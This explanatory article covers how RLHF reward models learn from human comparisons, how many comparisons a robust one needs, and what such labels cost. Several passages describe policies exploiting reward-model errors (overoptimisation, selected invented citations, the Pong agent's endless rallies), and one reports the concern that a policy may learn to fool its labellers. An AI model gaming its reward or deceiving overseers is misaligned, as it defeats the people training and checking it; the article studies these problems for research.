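# Human feedback shortages in reward modelling and synthetic preference data as a response

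## How a reward model learns from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. It suits goals that people can recognise but cannot write down as a formula, such as a helpful answer or a clear summary. The method became widely known with ChatGPT in 2022. Developers of chat assistants still use it late in training, after a language model has learned to predict text and has been trained on example questions with good answers.

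The policy is the model that writes responses to prompts. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score, a single number that should be higher for responses people would prefer. It learns to do this from human comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two responses and a label for the better one. The policy then learns from the reward model, which can score millions of responses without a person reading them.

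### A way to save human labels

Two groups independently proposed learning from relative judgements in 2011, calling it preference-based reinforcement learning, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023). The modern method is usually traced to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which applied the idea to neural networks that played Atari games and controlled simulated robots.

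Reinforcement learning agents learn by trial and error over hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so paying a person to rate every step would be too expensive. In "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", contractors instead watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and spent three to five seconds per pair picking the better one. A neural network fitted a reward function to their choices, and the agent trained against that network's output. On the robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well as those with access to the true reward. Atari games were harder, and 5,500 comparisons gave good results on some but failed on others. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward function, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of human time.

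In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, people judged under 1% of the agents' interactions with their environment. The team estimated that the learned reward model had cut the human interaction required by a factor of roughly a thousand. Reward models thus began as a way to save human labels. The team expected little benefit from saving more, since 5,000 Atari labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and the computing about $25. The labelling cost depended on a task that an untrained person can judge at a glance.

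The same experiments included an early test of artificial labels. In some runs, a program replaced the contractors and always chose the clip with the higher true reward. Human labels were usually somewhat less informative than the program's, partly because people made mistakes and differed from one another. On one robot task, human labels were clearly better, apparently because the instructions asked people to favour an upright robot, which helped the agent learn.

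### The training loop

For a language model, the process starts with a prompt and two responses, typically sampled from the model being trained. A person reads both and chooses the better one. Some developers ask for a graded answer, from "much better" to "much worse", but often reduce it to a plain choice before training, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). The chosen response may still be poor or even incorrect, because the person only judges which of the two is better.

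Developers then fit the reward model to the collected comparisons. Next, the policy generates responses to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. The updated policy's responses differ from the ones that people compared, so developers collect comparisons of the new responses and repeat the process.

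Kaufmann and colleagues point out that training the reward model as a separate stage has practical advantages. Researchers can apply the ordinary tools of supervised learning to it and test it in isolation, and the policy can keep learning from behaviour that nobody has labelled.

### From choices to scores

A choice is not a number, so the reward model needs a rule that connects the two. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each item a hidden strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's share of their combined strength. If the strength of a response is the exponential of its score r, the rule becomes:

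P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The predicted preference depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores predict an even split. When A scores 1 point higher, the prediction is that people choose A 73% of the time, and leads of 2 and 3 points raise that to 88% and 95%. Chess ratings work on the same principle. A score of 4 therefore means nothing by itself. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so the data also don't show whether a 4 on one prompt is worth as much as a 4 on another.

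The reward model itself is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of the whole text into one number. Training minimises the following loss, averaged over all comparisons:

loss = −log P(chosen response beats rejected response)

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, and therefore predicts that a person will choose A with 73% probability. If the person chooses A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the person chooses B, the loss is −ln 0.27, or 1.31, and the gradient on the score gap is nearly three times as large. If 100 people judge the same pair and 73 choose A, the average loss is lowest when the gap is almost exactly 1, so a well-fitted gap reflects how much people agree. When each pair has only one label, the reward model has to combine evidence from similar pairs. Its accuracy on new pairs depends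 on which similarities it learns.

The Bradley-Terry rule is an approximation. It implies that people almost never choose wrongly when the gap between scores is large, but real labellers make mistakes at a fairly steady rate. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers were random, which lowers the prediction for a gap of 1 from 73% to 71% and caps every prediction at 95%. A single score per response also cannot represent two groups of people with opposite tastes, only a compromise between them.

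### Optimising against the scores

The simplest way to use a finished reward model is best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. The policy does not change, and a larger n means stronger selection. Developers can also fine-tune the policy on the selected responses, which is called rejection sampling. Lambert reports that successful projects using this technique have generated 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt.

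Reinforcement learning goes further and alters the policy's parameters. Left alone, it would push the policy towards whatever scores highest, including text that no labeller ever saw. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

objective = average score − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. For a single response, the penalty is β times the logarithm of the response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the starting model. A response that has become ten times as likely receives a penalty of 2.3β. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and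 preserves variety in the responses. According to Lambert, it remains the most popular restraint of its kind in 2026.

The exact solution to this objective is a policy that multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by exp(r/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to one. A one-point advantage in score multiplies a response's odds against a rival by 2.7 when β is 1, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. A modest scoring error can therefore cause a large change in behaviour, and the penalty only limits the size of that change.

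### Why comparisons go stale

On-policy data are comparisons between responses from the current policy or a recent version of it. Christiano and colleagues showed early on why these data matter. In one variant of their experiment, they collected all the comparisons at the beginning instead of throughout training. In the game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it kept up endless identical rallies. The reward model had captured part of the goal from early play, but that part was a poor guide in the situations the agent reached later.

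Language models show a similar pattern, though the evidence is less clear. Each model has its own habits of phrasing, so comparisons of responses from a closely related model cover the kind of text that training will produce. Lambert notes that Meta gathered human comparisons for its Llama 2 models in 14 stages. He treats the need for on-policy data as a working assumption of the field that few have documented well. Two recent projects, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, did without such data when training a policy directly on comparisons, and took both responses in each pair from other companies' models. Where the assumption holds, existing human feedback becomes less useful each time the policy improves, and developers need new labels.

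### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on comparisons in one step. Rafailov and colleagues derived it by running the exact solution above backwards. If the best policy follows from the scores, the scores also follow from the policy:

r = β × log(policy probability / starting model probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the score gap. What remains can go straight into the Bradley-Terry loss:

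DPO loss = −log σ(β × log-ratio of chosen response − β × log-ratio of rejected response)

Here σ is the function 1/(1 + exp(−z)) from the Bradley-Terry formula, and each log-ratio compares the policy's probability for a response with the starting model's. If β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one, the implied score gap is 0.14, which predicts a 53% chance that the chosen response is preferred. Training widens this gap, and the policy also serves as a reward model. Researchers call this reward model implicit to distinguish it from an explicit one, which has its own scoring layer.

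DPO needs no sampling during training and far less computing than reinforcement learning, so it suits comparisons of many datasets, and much of the research on preference data reports only DPO results. If two policies differ only in their training pairs and one performs better, its pairs were more useful for training, at least with DPO. These results are weaker evidence of how an explicit reward model trained on the same pairs would score responses.

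Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared explicit and implicit reward models in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. On test data resembling the training data, the two performed about equally well, with the explicit model more accurate in 52% of experiments. On data from other sources, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of experiments, and the implicit model's accuracy was lower by 3% on average and 7% at worst. The gap also affected the policy. After two further rounds of training on newly sampled responses, a small model trained with scores from an explicit reward model won 13.9% of comparisons with GPT-4, while one trained with its own implicit rewards won 11.1%.

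A likely cause is implicit models' sensitivity to wording. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained explicit and implicit models to rank statements of agreement above statements of disagreement, then paraphrased the statements. Explicit models ranked every paraphrased pair correctly, while implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly, far worse than guessing. An explicit model scores the internal representation of a response, which largely encodes meaning. An implicit model bases its score on the probabilities of particular words, and raising the probability of one phrasing can lower that of another with the same meaning.

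The two teams got different results on new subject matter. Lin and colleagues found that explicit models did better after training on summaries of Reddit posts and testing on news, whereas Razin and colleagues found that implicit models did as well or better after training on general chat and testing on mathematics and code. Both teams used models of at most 8 billion parameters, so the size of the gap in larger models is uncertain. Basic DPO has a further limit at any model size, because its pairs are fixed in advance and training therefore doesn't search for responses that a reward model would overrate.

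### Three meanings of "robust"

Researchers call a reward model robust when it stays accurate on cases outside its training data. These include new prompts, such as legal questions for a model trained on chat, and new kinds of response to familiar prompts, especially those produced by optimising against the reward model. The model may also have to predict the choices of people unlike its labellers. Reward models learn from the pooled choices of many crowdworkers, and *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) argues that this pooling leaves open whose values the model encodes. Collecting more labels from the same workforce would not settle that question.

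The main concern in deciding how many comparisons a reward model needs is its accuracy on the responses that optimisation finds. Optimisation selects for the reward model's mistakes, whereas new prompts and new users arrive independently of them. If, purely for illustration, one response in a thousand had a flaw that made the reward model score it above all others, a test on a few hundred ordinary pairs would probably miss it. Best-of-4 sampling would encounter such a response on 0.4% of prompts and best-of-1,000 on 63%, and both would select it whenever it appeared.

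Reinforcement learning applies the same kind of selection through many small updates to the policy. Past some point, the score keeps rising while the responses stop improving or get worse, which is called overoptimisation. Lambert considers it unavoidable in RLHF because a learned score is only a proxy for what people want. Training the reward model on more comparisons can still delay it.

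## Estimating how many comparisons a robust reward model needs

The number of comparisons needed depends on which errors a developer is willing to accept. Statistical theory gives a fairly clear account of average accuracy on responses like those in the training data. Removing errors that are rare in the data but that an optimiser is likely to exploit takes far more comparisons, and researchers disagree about whether the number is many times larger or exponentially larger.

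### The bound for a simple reward model

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, worked out the simplest case. Their reward model describes each response by a fixed list of d numbers, called features, and scores it with a weighted sum of them. In a language model, the features could be the internal representation just before the last layer. People choose between responses according to the Bradley-Terry rule, and the reward model has to recover the d weights from n comparisons. The error that matters is the policy's shortfall, meaning how much less true reward it earns than the best possible policy. Leaving out a small term for the confidence level, the result is:

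shortfall ≤ C × √(d / n) × coverage

Halving the shortfall takes four times as many comparisons, and cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as many. Zhu and colleagues also proved that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

The coverage term measures how well the comparisons test the features that a good policy would use. Suppose a good policy always admits uncertainty when it should, but the two responses differ in this respect in only 1% of comparisons. If the other features are unrelated, the coverage term is 1/√0.01, or 10 times what it would be if every comparison tested the feature. Making up for this takes 100 times as many comparisons, which matches a simple count, since only 1 in 100 labels contains information about the feature.

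C also grows roughly exponentially with the range of possible scores, because people almost always agree about very unequal pairs, so their labels reveal little about the size of the gap. If scores can run from −3 to 3 instead of from −1 to 1, the bound requires about 19 times as many comparisons.

The guarantee applies only to a cautious policy. Zhu and colleagues subtract a penalty from the estimated reward that grows with its uncertainty, so unfamiliar kinds of response score lower. They also constructed a problem with only four possible responses in which a policy that simply maximises the fitted scores has an expected shortfall of at least 0.1, however large n is. In general, a response with few comparisons can win them by luck and end up with the highest score. Zhu and colleagues see the KL penalty used in practice as a rough substitute for their uncertainty penalty.

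The bound describes how the number of comparisons needed grows, but it doesn't give a figure, because nobody knows the right C or d for a large language model. Developers usually train the whole network, so the features change during training. A good starting model may already represent what people care about in a few directions, which would make the effective d small. If the model lacks a concept that people use in their judgements, no choice of weights will recover it.

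### What label noise costs

The Bradley-Terry rule already allows for some disagreement over close pairs. Mistakes beyond that, from haste or misreading, raise the requirement further. Suppose labellers pick the wrong response with probability e, independently of everything else. Counting a correct label as +1 and a wrong one as −1, the average signal shrinks from 1 to 1 − 2e. When each comparison says only a little about any one feature, the random variation stays about the same, so the number of labels has to rise by:

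1 / (1 − 2e)²

If labels are right 75% of the time, the error rate e is 0.25 and the multiplier is 4, so 100,000 such labels are worth about 25,000 perfect ones. The multiplier is 1.6 at 90% accuracy and 25 at 60%.

The formula assumes that errors are independent. If labellers share a bias, such as a liking for long answers, collecting more labels only reinforces that bias in the reward model. The formula also assumes that errors are equally likely on all pairs. In practice, labellers make more mistakes on pairs of similar quality, where a wrong label does less harm, so a measured error rate can overstate the harm.

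### Measured returns to more data

Much later work builds on the experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). Measuring overoptimisation with human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as a simulated annotator and defined its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of its comparisons. They then optimised against each smaller model and tracked the gold score.

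With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Above that, all of them improved with more data, and larger ones generally improved faster. Quadrupling the number of new comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times instead of once brought no gain.

For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed a simple curve:

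gold score = d × (α − β × d), where d = √KL

Here d is the distance the selected responses have moved from the starting model, not the number of features as before. α is the initial rate of improvement, and β is the rate at which overoptimisation sets in. The curve peaks at d = α/2β with a height of α²/4β. If better data halved β without changing α, the peak would be twice as high and the policy could move twice as far before reaching it. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it also held when they tested it at n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different curve, with log d in place of the second d.

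More comparisons raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation. However, α and β changed less regularly with the amount of data than with the size of the reward model, so the experiment gave no formula for how many comparisons a given amount of optimisation needs. It also cast doubt on whether a KL penalty could replace more data. The penalty affected the gold score in the same way as stopping training earlier, and it never raised the score at a given distance from the starting model, though the team warned that this result could depend on the training settings.

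*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) tested a more realistic pipeline, with policies and reward models of 9 billion to 200 billion parameters trained on chat, mathematics and code. More training data improved the reward model's choices in best-of-n selection, and adding new prompts helped more than adding responses to existing ones. The trained policy benefited only partly from these gains. Its performance improved quickly at first and then barely at all, even as its reward kept rising. Hou and colleagues suggest that inaccurate reward models may be one cause. They recommend collecting as much varied reward-model data as possible, but only a moderate number of high-quality prompts for the policy. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) supports the advice about prompts. Raising the share of newly collected prompts in policy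 training from 10% to 20% or 50% noticeably lowered performance.

The largest experiment on human preferences used existing votes instead of paid labels. For *WorldPM* (2025), Wang, Lin and colleagues trained models of 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million comparisons from public forums. With more data, the models kept getting better at spotting deliberately flawed responses, but their scores on tests of subjective preference showed no consistent trend. More data therefore helped most where many people share the same reasons for preferring a response.

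### How far a dataset can support optimisation

The newest work connects the amount of data directly to the amount of optimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the best achievable improvement in true reward grows roughly as:

gain ∝ √min(log M, K)

M is the number of comparisons and K is the maximum KL divergence allowed for the policy. When K is small, too little optimisation limits the true reward, so more comparisons don't help. When K is large, the limit comes from too few comparisons, and further optimisation doesn't increase the true reward and may reduce it.

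The theory models writing a good response as picking the best of many random draws. Each response has an independent, normally distributed reward, and M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses. The best of m draws lies about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the average, and this gap grows very slowly with m. If every comparison were relevant to every prompt, the gain would be at most 4.5 standard deviations with 10,000 comparisons and 5.4 with a million, an increase of about a fifth for a hundred times as much data.

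Under the same theory, a developer who keeps optimising needs at least 2.7 times as many comparisons for each additional unit of KL divergence. The construction that Aouad and colleagues use to prove the law achievable needs 7.4 times as many. For best-of-n sampling, doubling n therefore requires two to four times as many comparisons.

To test the law, the team used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the simulated annotator and trained reward models of 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons it had labelled. They then selected the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest model, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A log M curve explained 99.0%, too close to distinguish from √(log M) with the data available. For the larger models, √(log M) fitted significantly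 better. The pattern held when the team added realistic label noise that reversed a third of the labels.

The evidence in this setting supports diminishing returns well, but the exponential requirement rests on the severe assumption that comparing two responses reveals nothing about any third. Real reward models are meant to generalise from compared responses to new ones, and the theory represents this only through a single number for how often a response is relevant to a prompt. The good fit suggests that generalisation did not change the shape of the curve much for models of this size. Aouad and colleagues have not tested the law with human labels, reinforcement learning or comparisons collected as the policy changes.

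### The price of rare flaws

Average returns conceal the rare flaws that best-of-n sampling tends to select, and ordinary labelling finds them slowly. Suppose one response in 10,000 has a feature that earns the top score although people would dislike it, such as an official-looking but invented citation. Best-of-1,000 sampling would then pick a flawed response on 9.5% of prompts. Labellers who compare 5,000 ordinary pairs read 10,000 responses, so they would see the flaw about once on average and have a 37% chance of missing it entirely. Even if they see it, a single label is weak evidence, especially if a quarter of labels are wrong.

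Labellers would need about 50,000 ordinary comparisons to see the flaw ten times. If there are many flaws of this kind, the same comparisons can reveal several of them, but flaws that are ten times rarer need ten times as many comparisons.

Proving that a flaw is absent takes even more work than finding one. If a failure occurs with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives n ≈ 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three. A developer therefore needs about 300,000 checks with no failures to show with 95% confidence that a policy fails on fewer than 1 in 100,000 responses. If the checks turn up one failure, the requirement rises to about 474,000. If checkers overlook half of the failures, both numbers double.

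These checks must also use responses from the policy in question. A clean result for last month's policy is weak evidence once further training has shifted the policy toward other high-scoring responses. The rule applies to certifying a reward model, however, not to training it. A reward model might learn to avoid a whole class of flaws from a handful of examples, but confirming this by random sampling would still take hundreds of thousands of checks.

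### Why a low error rate is not enough

The same 1-in-10,000 flaw can also spread through reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Suppose the reward model overrates flawed responses by one point and scores all responses without the flaw equally. By the exact solution in the previous section, the optimised policy produces the flaw in 0.03% of its responses when β is 1 and in 69% when β is 0.1, although the reward model is equally accurate in both cases.

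Fluri, Lang and colleagues proved a general version of this point in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024). For a given data distribution, a low enough average error guarantees a good policy. But for any fixed error level above zero, there are data distributions on which a reward model can meet that level and still lead to a very bad policy. Regularisation such as a KL penalty does not remove the problem. The proof does not establish how often this happens.

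Experimental evidence is less worrying. Gao and colleagues compared reward models that had the same error on held-out comparisons but differed in size and amount of training data. They found weak signs that these models were about equally robust to best-of-1,000 selection. If this holds more widely, accuracy on held-out comparisons is a useful guide to robustness on average, though it can't rule out a particular rare flaw.

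Research on image classifiers and similar systems suggests that robustness requires additional data. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues considered a simple problem with two clusters of points in D dimensions. One labelled example can be enough to classify ordinary points accurately, but if an opponent can change every coordinate slightly, the number of examples needed grows roughly as √D. With 10,000 dimensions, robustness takes on the order of 100 times as many examples.

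The figure doesn't transfer directly to reward models. Schmidt and colleagues allowed only small changes to each input, whereas a policy can produce any text, subject to a KL penalty. Their adversary also searches for the worst possible change far more thoroughly than a policy does in training. Their result does establish that too little data can by itself cause a gap between ordinary and robust accuracy, even with an ideal learning method. It doesn't require every additional label to come from a person.

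### The claim of an exponential cost

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Position: The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*, make the most pessimistic estimate. They describe a trilemma in which no RLHF system can represent diverse human values, stay robust to attacks and changing conditions, and remain practical to train. For a global population, they estimate that the resources needed to combine representation with robustness grow as 2 to the power of the number of context dimensions, where a context is anything that might change what people want. They say true global representation needs 10 million to 100 million samples, while current projects collect only 1,000 to 10,000.

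The argument doesn't establish these numbers. Sahoo and colleagues say they prove the result, but the paper contains only an informal statement of the trilemma and a discussion of each trade-off. Their exponential formula counts computing operations, and they don't derive a number of human judgements from it. The requirement of 10 million to 100 million samples appears in the abstract with no calculation behind it. They acknowledge that their complexity analysis covers the worst case and may overstate the requirements in specific settings.

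The paper's definition of representation is also easier to satisfy than the headline figure implies. It requires the reward model's estimate of a policy's value to be within ε of the average value people assign to it. If people rate a policy on a scale from 0 to 1, standard sampling theory shows that about 18,000 randomly chosen people are enough to estimate the average to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. This number is the same for a population of a million or eight billion, so population size by itself does not make the requirement exponential. However, the number covers only one policy, and an average can hide a minority that strongly objects, so real representation would take more.

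The number of comparisons needed would grow exponentially with the number of contextual features if people had to judge every combination of circumstances separately. With 50 yes-or-no features, there are about 10¹⁵ combinations. If a weighted sum of the features predicted people's preferences, the bound from Zhu and colleagues would grow in proportion to the number of features. Actual preferences lie between these extremes, because some features interact and most do not. The trilemma is best read as a warning about what happens when judgements fail to generalise.

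The figure for current practice is also too low. It fits early work, such as the 5,500 comparisons that Christiano and colleagues used for Atari games. For its Llama 2 language models, Meta reported in 2023 that it had collected about 1.4 million human comparisons, 140 times the upper end of the range. The public Arena dataset from which Aouad and colleagues drew their prompts contains about 140,000 human preferences. Sahoo and colleagues' criticism that the pool of labellers is too narrow is better supported.

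### Whether corrections can keep up

Collecting comparisons throughout training changes the estimate of how many are needed, because people can see from the policy's behaviour where the reward model is wrong. Researchers disagree about how far this solves the problem.

Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR.AI set out the pessimistic case in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Human corrections help, but the policy may find new mistakes in the reward model faster than people can label them. It may also learn to fool the labellers, whose corrections would then make the reward model worse.

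Part of the evidence comes from the board game Go. The Go program KataGo had trained extensively against strong opponents. Gleave's team trained an adversary with less than 14% of KataGo's computing budget, and it beat a superhuman version of KataGo in 97% of games. Despite its high average skill, KataGo had a weakness that a much weaker system could find. The comparison with RLHF is imperfect because KataGo could not learn from its defeats while the adversary trained, whereas a reward model that receives new human labels can learn from its mistakes.

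The number of corrections needed depends on how far each one generalises. Suppose 20 quirks of style can each inflate a score and can occur in any combination. If a correction teaches the reward model to ignore one quirk wherever it appears, 20 corrections might be enough. If it fixes only the exact combination that people saw, there are about a million combinations to correct. In the worst case, the number of labels would grow exponentially with the complexity of the task, and people might as well judge the policy's responses directly instead of training a reward model.

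On the optimistic view, a reward model only has to be accurate on responses that the current policy is likely to produce, and only until the next round of labels arrives. Each round makes a little more optimisation safe. On this view, a lack of robustness is only an inefficiency that makes developers collect labels more often, and they have a commercial reason to reduce it.

In the rare-flaw example, about 9.5 of 100 responses chosen by best-of-1,000 sampling contain the flaw. Labellers can see them all in 50 comparisons, whereas finding as many in ordinary responses would take 47,500. Labels on optimised responses are therefore about 950 times as informative about this flaw, because optimisation concentrates the reward model's mistakes. The advantage lasts only until the policy shifts to another flaw, and it requires labellers to recognise the flaw.

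Results on model size partly support the optimists. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, larger reward models generally learned faster from additional comparisons, though they needed about as many as small ones before they learned anything. Increasing the policy's size from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters also did not make it exploit the reward model more. Both policies reached their peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between the reward model's score and the gold score. These models are tiny by current standards, and the gold model, by definition, could not be exploited.

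The exponential relation that Aouad and colleagues found applies to comparisons collected before optimisation begins, but the optimistic argument depends on collecting them as it proceeds. No experiment has yet measured how many new labels each further unit of KL divergence requires when fresh comparisons are collected at every stage. That measurement would show which side is closer to the truth. For tasks that people can judge reliably, the concentration of errors favours the optimists. Their case is weaker for tasks where people struggle to tell a good response from a convincing one, because repeated labelling then no longer reliably corrects errors.

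### How the requirement may change

How much human data training will eventually need affects how developers should organise its collection today. If a few thousand comparisons are enough, experts can discuss each one, and the public could even have a say in them. If training takes millions, developers must delegate the labelling, write instructions that many people interpret the same way, and guard against careless or malicious workers.

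Fewer comparisons may be enough, for several reasons. Larger pretrained models usually learn a task from fewer examples. Training can proceed in many rounds, and perhaps only the last few need carefully checked labels. A model that already understands people well may also need very little information to learn what they want from it. "Do what the user intends" is a short instruction, and human data might only have to direct the model towards a concept it has already learned. Models could then do most of the reasoning about which responses are good for people, with human labels keeping that reasoning tied to what people want.

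Other considerations suggest that a robust reward model may need more comparisons. A reward is a single number and carries little information, and reinforcement learning from scratch can take tens or hundreds of millions of trials to master a simple video game. RLHF may seem to need little training at present because it mostly brings out abilities that a model acquired in pretraining. Teaching abilities that go beyond its training text could take much longer optimisation, and therefore many more corrections. People also have more to specify in more specialised tasks. For example, an instruction to respect a patient's wishes leaves many judgements open in a difficult medical decision.

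If developers apply RLHF to more and harder tasks, they could need as many labels in total as before, or more, even if each task needs far fewer. Using models to judge more of the comparisons would reduce the human share, but it could also introduce errors that no person has examined. A model with information about how its developers will evaluate it may be able to exploit those errors more easily, which would be a reason to keep collecting human comparisons even when synthetic ones are plentiful.

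## What human comparisons cost and what limits their supply

Published estimates put most human comparisons at between $1 and $10, though one that takes an expert half an hour costs far more. At these prices a large AI company can afford millions of comparisons. Shortages occur where few people are qualified to judge, where labels arrive too slowly to keep up with the policy, and where nobody can judge the responses reliably.

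### The price of one comparison

Crowdworkers, who do short online tasks with little training, are the cheapest source. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a new dataset would cost $1.30 per comparison in crowdworker labour alone. The estimate is based on a 2022 project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for 39,000 to 45,000 samples. Lambert gives a wider range for 2026, from about $1 per comparison to more than $10 per prompt.

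Hourly pay explains much of the spread. *AI Trainer Salary*, a guide from Mercor, which recruits people to train AI systems, put average pay at $31 an hour in early 2026. At that rate, a comparison that takes three minutes costs $1.55. Experts earn more. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Mercor advertised an average of $86 an hour, and by late November Mercor's website gave $90. Mercor's *Expert Model Trainer*, a listing for specialists, offers $50 to $140 an hour.

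The customer pays more than the worker receives. The research firm Sacra estimates that payments to contractors make up 60% to 70% of Mercor's gross revenue. At that share, an expert earning $90 an hour would cost the customer about $130 to $150 an hour, or roughly $7 for a three-minute comparison. If the expert needs half an hour to compare two legal briefs, that comparison would cost $64 to $75.

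### A budget for a million comparisons

A million comparisons cost $1.3 million at the crowdworker price and $10 million at $10 each. At three minutes each, they take 50,000 hours. One person working 2,000 hours a year would need 25 years, while 500 people working full-time could finish in two and a half weeks.

Three minutes is a low estimate for the kind of text that labellers now read. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset from NVIDIA in which the conversation leading up to each comparison averages about 2,600 characters and each of the two responses about 1,700. Together that is roughly 1,000 words, or four minutes of reading at 250 words a minute, before the labeller checks any facts. Labellers also had to justify each choice in a sentence or two.

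Wang's team asked three to five people to judge each pair. With three judgements per pair, comparing a million pairs would cost $3.9 million to $30 million and take 150,000 hours even at three minutes per judgement.

### Buying from a vendor

Many developers buy comparisons from companies that recruit and manage labellers. Lambert says these vendors are short of capacity and tend to favour customers with large budgets or famous names, so a newcomer may have to wait for data. Before labelling starts, the customer and vendor agree on detailed instructions that cover priorities and awkward cases. For mathematics and programming, the customer has to reserve labellers weeks ahead and can't easily postpone the work if the model isn't ready.

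In Lambert's example, a small contract costs about $500,000 and provides comparisons in weekly batches over six weeks. The customer spends the first weeks checking labels and refining the instructions, and throws away a larger share of the early batches than of later ones. It hopes to see the data improve its model by the fourth or fifth week.

For $500,000, a developer can buy about 385,000 comparisons at $1.30 each or 50,000 at $10 each. If the six batches are equal in size and the customer discards the first two, each usable comparison costs 50% more, or $1.95 and $15 respectively.

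The customer also needs a working training pipeline before the first batch arrives, because the vendor can only correct problems that the customer finds in time. Teams without one may have to keep paying for comparisons of responses from a model they no longer trust. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on comparisons that never contributed to a final model. He also reports that some vendors delivered what they promised only after customers threatened legal or financial action. Standard contracts often forbid customers to publish what they make with the data, so another team may have to pay again for similar comparisons.

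### Why the cost recurs

Comparisons become less useful as the policy changes, and a team at Meta has measured how quickly this can happen. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a chat model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team kept collecting comparisons and added each new batch to the reward model's training data.

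A reward model trained on data up to late September 2024 predicted 72.5% of labellers' choices in the September batch. Its accuracy fell to between 56% and 58% on the next three batches, from October to December. In a second set, where labellers chatted with the characters themselves, accuracy fell from 61% to between 50% and 51%, about the same as guessing. Adding the October comparisons to the training data raised accuracy on the October batch to 72% but left it at 56% on November's. The December model, trained on all four batches, predicted 74% to 75% of choices in each batch of the first set. The reward model therefore needed new comparisons to judge new responses, though the old comparisons remained useful for judging earlier ones.

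These results don't show how much of the decline came from changes in the policy, because users' conversations and the product's features also changed. The developer needs new labels either way, so the cause makes little difference to the budget.

Nie and colleagues also learned how far they could safely optimise between rounds. When they trained version 12, the reward model scored the new version's responses above the previous version's 70.7% of the time on user conversations, but the team's measure of how deeply users engaged fell by 2.9% in a live test. They now aim for about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning. Smaller steps mean more rounds of labelling for the same total change in the policy.

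Meta followed a similar routine for its general-purpose models. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the company collected 14 weekly batches of comparisons. As the model improved, the better response became harder to pick, and the share of pairs that labellers considered nearly equal rose sharply. For the next generation, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta collected new comparisons in each of six rounds and made the prompts more complex as the model improved.

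A developer who bought 50,000 new comparisons for each of 15 versions would pay about $1 million to $7.5 million for the total of 750,000. Deciding how often to buy them is difficult. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) points out that relabelling too often wastes information in the existing labels, while waiting too long lets the policy reach responses that the reward model scores inaccurately.

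### What developers have collected

The largest known human preference dataset for a language model is still the one Meta built for Llama 2. Later public datasets are much smaller, partly because their creators spent more on each comparison. The sizes below come from Wang and colleagues and from *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what developers disclose.

| Dataset | Year | Human comparisons | Public |
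|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summaries | 2020 | 179,000 | Yes |
| Anthropic, helpfulness and harmlessness | 2022 | about 160,000 | Yes |
| Meta, Llama 2 | 2023 | about 1.4 million | No |
| NVIDIA, HelpSteer2-Preference | 2024 | 9,125 | Yes |
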